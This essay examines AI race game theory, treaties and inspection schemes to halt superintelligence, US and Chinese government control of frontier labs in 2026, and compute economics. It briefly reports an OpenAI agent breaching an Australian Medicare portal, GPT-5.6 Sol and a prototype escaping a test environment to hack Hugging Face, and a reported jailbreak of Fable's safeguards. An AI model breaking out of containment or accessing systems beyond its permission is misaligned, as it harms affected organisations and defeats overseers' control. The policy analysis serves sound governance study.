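If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it should race. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, then on average restraint is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so the chance that China holds back needs to be only above one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

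The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, America would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that China was holding back to hold back itself. If it were above 10, America would want to race even if it trusted China completely, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. So the disagreement is largely about how good winning would be. A government that expects victory to end in war or the loss of control should value it much less than one that expects to rule safely afterwards. Wanting to dominate others, and not only to survive, would make a government value it more.

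RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes the more pessimistic approach, modeling the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that cooperation could become possible when his models include shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment. Neither kind of model can show what real leaders believe about those dangers.

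Another example from Katzke and Futerman shows why a country might race even if it fears superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that their own AI will escape control. They also see a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if they stop, which they consider just as bad. They will keep going, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. If inspections reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5 per cent, the same leaders would choose to stop, even if the inspections were imperfect and the leaders cared only about the United States.

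### What states could agree to

MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence but let people keep using existing AI. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Developers could do somewhat smaller runs under supervision.

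To enforce the limit, governments would have to find and register their AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a processor from 2022, would have to move to a site that inspectors could monitor. An H100 can do about 10^15 of the relevant calculations per second, so 16 of them can do about 1.6 × 10^16. Even running perfectly and without a break, they would need about two years to reach the limit of 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered group of chips could therefore break the rule only very slowly, and hiding a larger group would be illegal.

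The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. Many scientists would find this ban the hardest part to accept, because it restricts ideas as well as machines. The drafters admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

William MacAskill proposed a global convention on the intelligence explosion in 2026. Countries might find it easier to attend a convention than to accept MIRI's proposed halt, because they could attend without first agreeing on the rules. But conventions are slow, and if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill expects, one year of negotiations would see as much progress as ten years do now. By the end, the leading country might no longer need anyone else's agreement. To avoid this, the delegates would have to meet early, or the leading developers would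 have to wait for them.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say they think a traditional treaty on AI would fail because armies and ordinary businesses use nearly the same systems, and inspectors could hardly check one without learning secrets about the other. They suggest a smaller club instead, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it special hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to rich markets. This could make ordinary military AI easier to regulate, but would do little about an intelligence explosion that began in a commercial laboratory.

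Katzke and Futerman use an earlier theory by the same two scholars to reach a more hopeful conclusion. The theory holds that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the weapon is not already part of the wider economy. AI in general meets neither condition. But a project to build superintelligence would need exceptionally large data centres, and nobody would depend on its results before it was finished. A treaty could therefore restrict such projects and leave most AI alone. This was easier to argue in 2024. Companies now train their most powerful models partly to do the research that could lead to superintelligence, and then sell those models to the public.

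States would also have to decide how to respond to cheating. Katzke and Futerman hope that strong enforcement would rarely be necessary, because governments that understood the danger would not want to cheat. Yudkowsky was much less trusting in a 2023 article for *Time*, which called for countries to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. Such a treaty would depend on a threat much like MAIM's, though everyone would have agreed on the red line beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to treaties, because they think rivals will not trust a promise to stop unless they can detect a violation and respond to it.

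### What outsiders would have to observe

Sabotage and treaties require different kinds of information. A government that wants to sabotage a dangerous project has to know what its rival's AI can do now and may soon be able to do. Spies might copy test results or report that a laboratory has started to automate its research, but someone still has to interpret the evidence, and a mistake could start a war. The government only has to find the leading projects, though, not count every chip in the country.

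Inspectors enforcing MIRI's draft agreement would count chips and check how long each group had been training a model, so they would not have to judge how capable the model was. If the figures looked wrong, they could ask for another inspection before anyone considered using force. But they would have to account for nearly all the chips, because a single hidden data centre could break the agreement.

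Katzke and Futerman are confident that a state could not hide a superintelligence project for long. Satellites can see large data centres, and other countries can follow the purchases of chips and electricity. Employees might also report violations. Anthropic thinks training runs are easy to hide. Both can be right, because a building may be visible from space even though nobody outside can tell whether its computers are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the building, or to chips that could securely report their activity.

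Governments would worry about what else inspectors might learn. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a country is keeping its promise, but not enough to help an enemy attack it. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping military AI in separate data centres, so that inspectors would have no reason to visit them. But those data centres would be a good place to hide a forbidden project, unless inspectors could at least count the chips there.

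Delaney thinks better inspection methods are worth developing whether or not MAIM is a good idea. Without them, each country may suspect the other of cheating on an agreement and decide to break it first. Even a standoff that began with threats would become more stable if both sides could prove they had stopped.

Inspections also become less effective as algorithms improve. If researchers found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the calculations, the 16 chips that needed two years to reach MIRI's limit could produce the same model in about ten weeks. To maintain the same level of safety, the coalition would have to lower the training limit from 10^24 calculations to 10^23 and register much smaller groups of chips. After several such discoveries, inspectors might have to monitor computers in universities and small businesses. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming GPU could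 run a human-level AI, they would eventually have to monitor people's homes, which would give the inspectorate some of the powers of a world government.

MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. As the Gladstone investigators heard, one expert can explain a major improvement to another in minutes, and no satellite can detect that conversation. The ban would be easier to enforce against research by AI, which needs a lot of compute, so limiting large data centres would also slow the discovery of better algorithms. Small groups of people could still make progress, though probably much more slowly.

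Better algorithms would weaken MAIM too. Rivals can threaten to attack a country's one enormous data centre, but if better algorithms let the country do the same work in dozens of ordinary buildings, its rivals may not know which ones to attack.

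## Will governments notice in time and take control?

A government cannot restrain or take over an AI project until it has some idea of what the project is doing. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a March 2025 essay, reports that many people who work on AI safety are certain governments will step in too late to matter, while others are just as certain they will step in in time.

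### Two predictions

People who expect governments to be late are usually thinking of a fast takeoff. If a company went from human-level AI research to superintelligence in a few months, it might finish before officials had been briefed. AI is also harder for politicians to understand than COVID-19 was. In early 2020, most of them could grasp what a virus was, and virologists were eager to warn them. AI developers who expect rough treatment from the state have a reason to keep quiet.

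Others expect the security agencies to notice an intelligence explosion in advance. The 2025 essay argues that elected politicians may be slow to take AGI seriously, but that national security officials, whose job is to think about the balance of power, will have plenty of evidence before AGI arrives. Governments took control of nuclear weapons and slowed the spread of missiles, but failed to control cryptography. A company also cannot easily escape the government of the country where its staff live and work, so it would have to complete its takeoff before that government decided what to do.

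The disagreement is therefore partly about speed. Governments may well notice a takeoff that lasts five years and miss one that lasts five months.

A government that notices may still not want to own the laboratories. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government would probably not nationalise them outright. Instead, it would add controls through rules, contracts and closer oversight as AI became more important to national security. The companies would keep their owners but lose much of their freedom. The 2025 essay imagines an even gentler beginning, in which a couple of officials visit each leading laboratory and ask to follow its progress, saying that the arrangement is unofficial and that they hope it stays that way.

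### What American law already allows

The same essay argues that the US government already has the laws it needs. The rules on exporting technology with military uses are so broad that officials could threaten a company with legal action before formally classing AI as a military technology. They could also classify research or use the Defense Production Act. The essay was not written by a lawyer and relies partly on summaries from two chatbots, but the events of June 2026 support the point about exports.

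Seizing a company is much harder than frightening one. The government would need legal authority and would have to pay the compensation that the Constitution requires. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not given him that power. The case took less than two months, which is quick for a court but could be a long time in an intelligence explosion.

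Congress can give the government the authority to take control if it wants to. In 1946 it passed a law making the government the sole owner of the country's fissile material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It did so a year after the bombing of Hiroshima had shown what the technology could do.

Milder measures can also run into legal trouble. To license AI models, an agency would normally have to write rules and defend them in court, which is slow. Courts also strongly dislike censorship in advance, such as an order that stops researchers from publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should protect free speech anyway. An article on the legal site Just Security predicts that courts would immediately block compulsory licensing that lacked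 a plausible basis in statute.

A company, however, has to decide whether to obey an order before any court decides whether the order is lawful.

### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos Preview model was extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software. The White House prepared an executive order in response and invited AI executives to the signing in late May, which it then abruptly postponed, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The version President Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

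The full text of the order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. Developers can then choose to give the government early access. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

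This arrangement could easily miss an intelligence explosion. The tests measure hacking, so a model that was excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking might not be covered. The 30 days also depend on when the developer plans to share the model with outsiders, and a company that kept its best model for its own research would have no date for sharing it. The company could still ask the government to assess a model under development, but the order wouldn't require it to.

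### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to deny all foreign nationals access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

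The letter did not explain the danger in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials apparently believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, a task other public models could also do. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But the US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so it could have objected earlier.

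Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power it used. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. The department cited, among other authorities, a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it banned access for foreigners from every country.

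It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or code. The department had itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

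The government could reply that foreigners can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But the rules on releases to foreigners exclude finished software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

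The department began to ease its restrictions within days. By 27 June it had let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and it controlled which companies could use the models (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement, and Fable 5 began to return the next day (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

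In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, among other commitments, according to a letter from the commerce secretary reported by the German broadcaster DW. The department kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* that the letter contains no criteria for restoring them and no standard for other companies.

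### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to make it widely available on 26 June, but that day released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company did not think that this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

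No published order required OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but it had just seen the government ban exports of Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this ban was an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to business, also concludes in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory approval.

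The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Two months later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would make it harder for American allies to judge for themselves how far AI has advanced.

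The US government completed the framework about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos. If AI research were moving ten times faster than normal, more than three years' worth of progress would happen in that time. The government was much quicker to give an order than to write rules. The Commerce Department acted against Fable three days after its launch, and Anthropic complied the same day.

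The quick order was not obviously wise. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites a critic who said the administration had created an arbitrary licensing system that applied only after a model's release. The critic also suspected that officials were motivated less by worry about the model than by a grudge against its maker.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

That suspicion came from a dispute earlier in the year. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology, according to the think tank Al Habtoor Research Centre. By April the two sides were fighting in two federal courts. They were still in court in August, according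 to the Center for American Progress.

OpenAI signed a contract for classified military work within about a day of the government's move against Anthropic. The Pentagon therefore had another supplier and did not need to seize Anthropic's models. If only one company had a system the armed forces considered essential, officials would find it much harder to accept a refusal.

The government also runs its own AI projects. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, uses the department's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data to develop AI for research, with help from AI companies. The mission gives the government some of what a larger national project would need, but the companies still train their best models themselves.

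### The NSA and cryptography

The security agencies took a more direct interest in research later in the year. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and a government AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies agreed.

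Citing the *New York Times*, Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA wanted the two companies to confine any further cryptography research to a small team working closely with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat. Three days later, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

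VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He names no sources, but his account fits with the president's decision in October to put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. The Associated Press also reports that, a few days earlier, AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

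These events support the prediction that security agencies would step in. The NSA took AI seriously well before anyone had built superintelligence, and it tried to influence research as well as product launches. But it seems to have learned of the cryptographic discoveries from the companies. American intelligence agencies face strict legal limits on spying at home, so they may depend on companies to volunteer such information.

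### How Beijing directs its companies

China has required approval for public AI services since 2023. Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued that July, a company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this power as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may output. It warns that Washington could end up with a similar system, because a government that can block a company's revenue can demand almost anything in return for approval.

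The Chinese rules do not apply to a company that develops AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they, like the American order, are poorly designed for spotting an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory.

But Beijing has other ways to influence companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. That August, the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek had persistent trouble training its next model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's for training, which delayed the model.

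Chinese state bodies also own small stakes in some technology companies. In 2021 one took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. A director can ask questions that an outside regulator would not think of, so the Chinese government may find out about a breakthrough sooner than the American government would. But the DeepSeek case suggests that officials can press a company to use particular equipment without running its research, and that their advice may slow that research down.

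### What governments learned late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government took about three months to learn that its own computers had been breached, finding out only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia also had far less power over OpenAI than the US government did.

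In another case, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The US administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch less than two weeks earlier, but that clearance did nothing to contain the prototype.

The leading companies routinely have stronger models than the ones they sell, so anyone who judges AI by its public products will somewhat underestimate it. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that voluntary reports from companies have proved insufficient. He wants compulsory incident reporting, power to investigate serious incidents, and more information about how companies use models internally. Compulsory reporting would help only if the company noticed the incident. Officials would learn more about an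 approaching intelligence explosion from regular information about internal use, because the explosion might not involve any accident.

### Secret intelligence explosions

A company might hide an intelligence explosion. It could automate its research and pull far ahead while the public, and perhaps its own government, thought progress was normal. Secrecy would protect the company from thieves and from officials who might shut it down or take it over, and could keep rivals from speeding up in response. Meanwhile, the company could pay some of its bills by selling older or weaker models.

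A company might be able to hide an intelligence explosion from governments by limiting how many people knew about it. If AI did most of the research, a few scientists might be enough to direct thousands of AI workers. The company could read everything those workers wrote and erase their memories, and they would have no friends or journalists to talk to outside work. The company could also move its junior researchers to other projects instead of dismissing them, so that nobody noticed a sudden wave of departures.

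People might not believe a scientist who did speak out. The public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI, so a warning that a model was greatly speeding up research could sound like advertising unless documents supported it. Outsiders might notice that a company had far more computing power than its customers could be using, but to confirm this they would need to know how much computing power each model required and how many people were using it.

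There are still good reasons to doubt that a company could keep the secret for long. Investors usually want to see products and customers before they provide tens of billions of dollars. Foreign spies would be looking for this kind of breakthrough. Progress might also speed up gradually enough for officials to see the trend. And if only two or three companies had the resources to attempt an intelligence explosion, a competent government would have few to monitor.

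The talks about cryptography are some evidence on both sides. They began in the summer, and the companies and government agencies involved kept them secret for months. A short takeoff could be over in that time. But they were keeping the secret from the public, and the companies had told the government themselves. The companies had little to gain from a foreign spy stealing their discoveries. A company that feared losing control of its business would have less reason to tell the government, and the sudden ban on Fable may have made that fear more reasonable.

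### Powers used and powers held back

The American measures of 2026 differed greatly in how much choice they left the companies.

| Measure | Could the company refuse? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to covered models | Yes, on paper | Framework finished in August but not published |
| Ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not without defying a legal order | Both models offline for all customers from 12 June; Fable 5 back from 1 July |
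| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Yes, but it risked retaliation | Broad launch approved after 12 days |
| Supply chain risk label for Anthropic | No, though it could sue | Court cases still running in August |
| Request to pause cryptography research | Apparently | Unclear whether every company complied |

Washington has therefore used access, delay and denial, along with its power as a customer. It has not taken ownership of a frontier developer, although officials have reportedly discussed buying shares, and it has not openly told a developer what to research. Asking companies to stop working on one branch of mathematics comes closest of the measures listed, but a government that can ask for a pause may still lack the staff to run a laboratory. Beijing has gone a little further on ownership, taking small stakes and board seats, and has pressed at least one developer over its choice of chips.

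This is already a good deal of soft nationalisation, and it happened within a year. Most of it, however, affects who may use a finished model. An intelligence explosion would depend on how a company used its models internally, and governments know least about that. Even at the height of the dispute over Fable, the Commerce Department's letter did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using Mythos 5 to help build its successor.

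## What does it take to compete at the frontier?

Washington could hold back frontier models in 2026 with a letter to one company and a request to another, partly because so few companies make them. If any group with a good idea could train one, no government could keep track of them all. In 2008 Yudkowsky gave $100 million as an example of what a determined group might raise, which is about what Anthropic now spends on compute every day.

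### The price of entry

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Both companies rent most of the hardware they use, mainly from cloud companies that spend even more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year. By October, the plans Fortune reported for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone came to about $740 billion. Some of this money pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers.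 The developers' own bills are therefore a better guide to what a newcomer would have to pay.

The largest AI data centre is probably SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, as revised on 27 November, lists it at 1,246 megawatts, about one and a half times the average power use of the city of San Diego. It has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s and cost an estimated $47.2 billion. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had ranked an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with 1,037 megawatts. About one in five of these estimates is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, which makes the ranking uncertain but doesn't change the overall scale. At the same price per unit, $100 million would buy the equivalent of about 3,100 H100s, or about 0.2 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power.

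A newcomer would also have to buy more computing power each year to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, if a group bought the same amount every year, its share of the new supply would fall by 60 per cent a year. The world's capacity to run AI agents has grown even faster, by 4.6 times in a year.

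Talent has let small groups make up for some of this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills needed to advance the frontier. Thirty of the best would be a serious research team anywhere, but that may soon change. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), once AI matches expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's models, a single frontier developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on the compute it already has.

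### What small groups can get cheaply

AI agents also make small groups more productive. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

This is impressive evidence that one person can now direct work that would once have needed a large team. However, mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s. The agents rewrote the proof in a language that a computer can check, so they could find out at once whether each step was right. AI research rarely has such a clear test. The researcher also worked for the company that makes the agents, whereas an outsider would have had to pay for them.

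Outsiders can at least download a strong model for free. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly sold closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general capabilities index, and six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

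These figures all exclude the stronger models that the leading companies keep to themselves, so the true distance to the frontier is greater. Moonshot and Amazon are also large companies, and a smaller team that builds on their work depends on them continuing to give away very expensive models.

Companies can also catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, because it saves much of the original research. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. The Next Web reported that in September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

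Nobody outside the Chinese developers knows how much distilling US models helped them. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation can help a follower stay close, but it is a poor way to take the lead. The follower can learn only from models it can access, and it still needs chips to train its own. If a company kept its best model for internal research, as it well might during an intelligence explosion, outsiders could not distill it.

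### Can better ideas replace computing power?

A small group's best hope is an idea that makes large data centres unnecessary. Developing one takes both thought and compute for experiments. If thought can substitute for compute, a team with few chips can get by with fewer, better-chosen experiments. If thought and compute are complements, a clever idea is of little use until someone tests it on many chips.

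How much frontier research depends on large experiments also affects whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone. If large experiments are essential, a million AI systems doing research will spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from what companies had bought. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, that would suggest that one can replace the other. The relationship they estimated is

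ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant,

where *K* is the compute used for research, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. The number *σ* is called the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from accounts and job adverts, and compute prices from rental rates. They estimated *σ* at 2.58, which means that if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use about six times as much compute per researcher.

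Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest models, so that each experiment takes more compute as the models grow. They counted how many experiments of that size a company could run, instead of using its total research compute. This time they estimated *σ* at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

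If *σ* is below 1, software alone can cause an explosion only if ideas get so much easier to find as research advances that human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If *σ* is above 1, software alone can cause an explosion even if ideas get harder to find, as long as this doesn't happen too quickly.

Neither estimate is very solid. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. A later Epoch AI estimate suggests that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs, though the categories may not match exactly. The first estimate fell from 2.58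 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

Both joined a larger team that returned to the subject in September 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the earlier findings inconclusive and ask a different question: how much would better AI have to improve research for progress to keep accelerating, even if companies added no staff or chips?

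One estimate of whether AI progress will keep accelerating multiplies three numbers. The first is the return on research. Algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so the estimate uses a value of 1. The second is how much a model improves as algorithms become more efficient. It gains roughly 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index each time efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity. Progress keeps accelerating if the product is greater than 1, so each point has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

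Anthropic's engineers said in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. The benefit had been roughly zero in early 2025, and Claude's score had since risen by 16 points, so each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent (ln(4)/16). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure may be lower. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the effect is growing.

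A different choice of input can reverse this result. One of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithms becoming ten times more efficient each year, not three. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. They suggest that the companies could supply better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and comparing their progress, but note that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

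*TasteVal* (2026) tests more directly whether extra thinking can reduce the need for experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 generally used its experimental compute more efficiently when it spent longer reasoning about what to try. In the most thorough setting, it was 1.38 times as efficient as in the second most thorough, at 53 per cent more total cost. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the last increase in reasoning may have brought no benefit.

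### Who gains from better algorithms

Past discoveries have mostly helped developers with a lot of compute. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the sources of this gain by training small models with and without various improvements. At small scale, it could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

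Most of the remaining gain seems to come from improvements that work better in bigger models. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The older design needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size.

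Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may also have found these methods because they were looking for ways to use more chips. If so, there may be good methods for small computers that few people have looked for. This lends some support to Byrnes's idea that a powerful new algorithm might run on a single gaming GPU.

A small group is generally at a disadvantage, whether or not compute limits experiments. If compute is the limit, the company with the most chips can run the most experiments. If it isn't, thinking matters more, but AI systems will do much of the thinking, and they also run on chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a company can run is proportional to its compute, so a company with 400 times as many chips as a start-up could run 400 times as many AI researchers if both used the same AI system.

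### Who controls the chips

A state can restrict access to chips even when it owns no AI company. Chinese developers had avoided American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

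The rule could slow Moonshot considerably. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The newspaper doesn't name its sources, and the US government may still grant some licences. But a delay would affect anyone who relies on Moonshot's free models, which are about three months behind the frontier. If they fell far enough behind, small groups everywhere might have to use Amazon's, which are about six months behind.

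China can make its own chips, but it cannot yet match American data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 5 per cent of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 also has about two and a half times as much computing power per megawatt.

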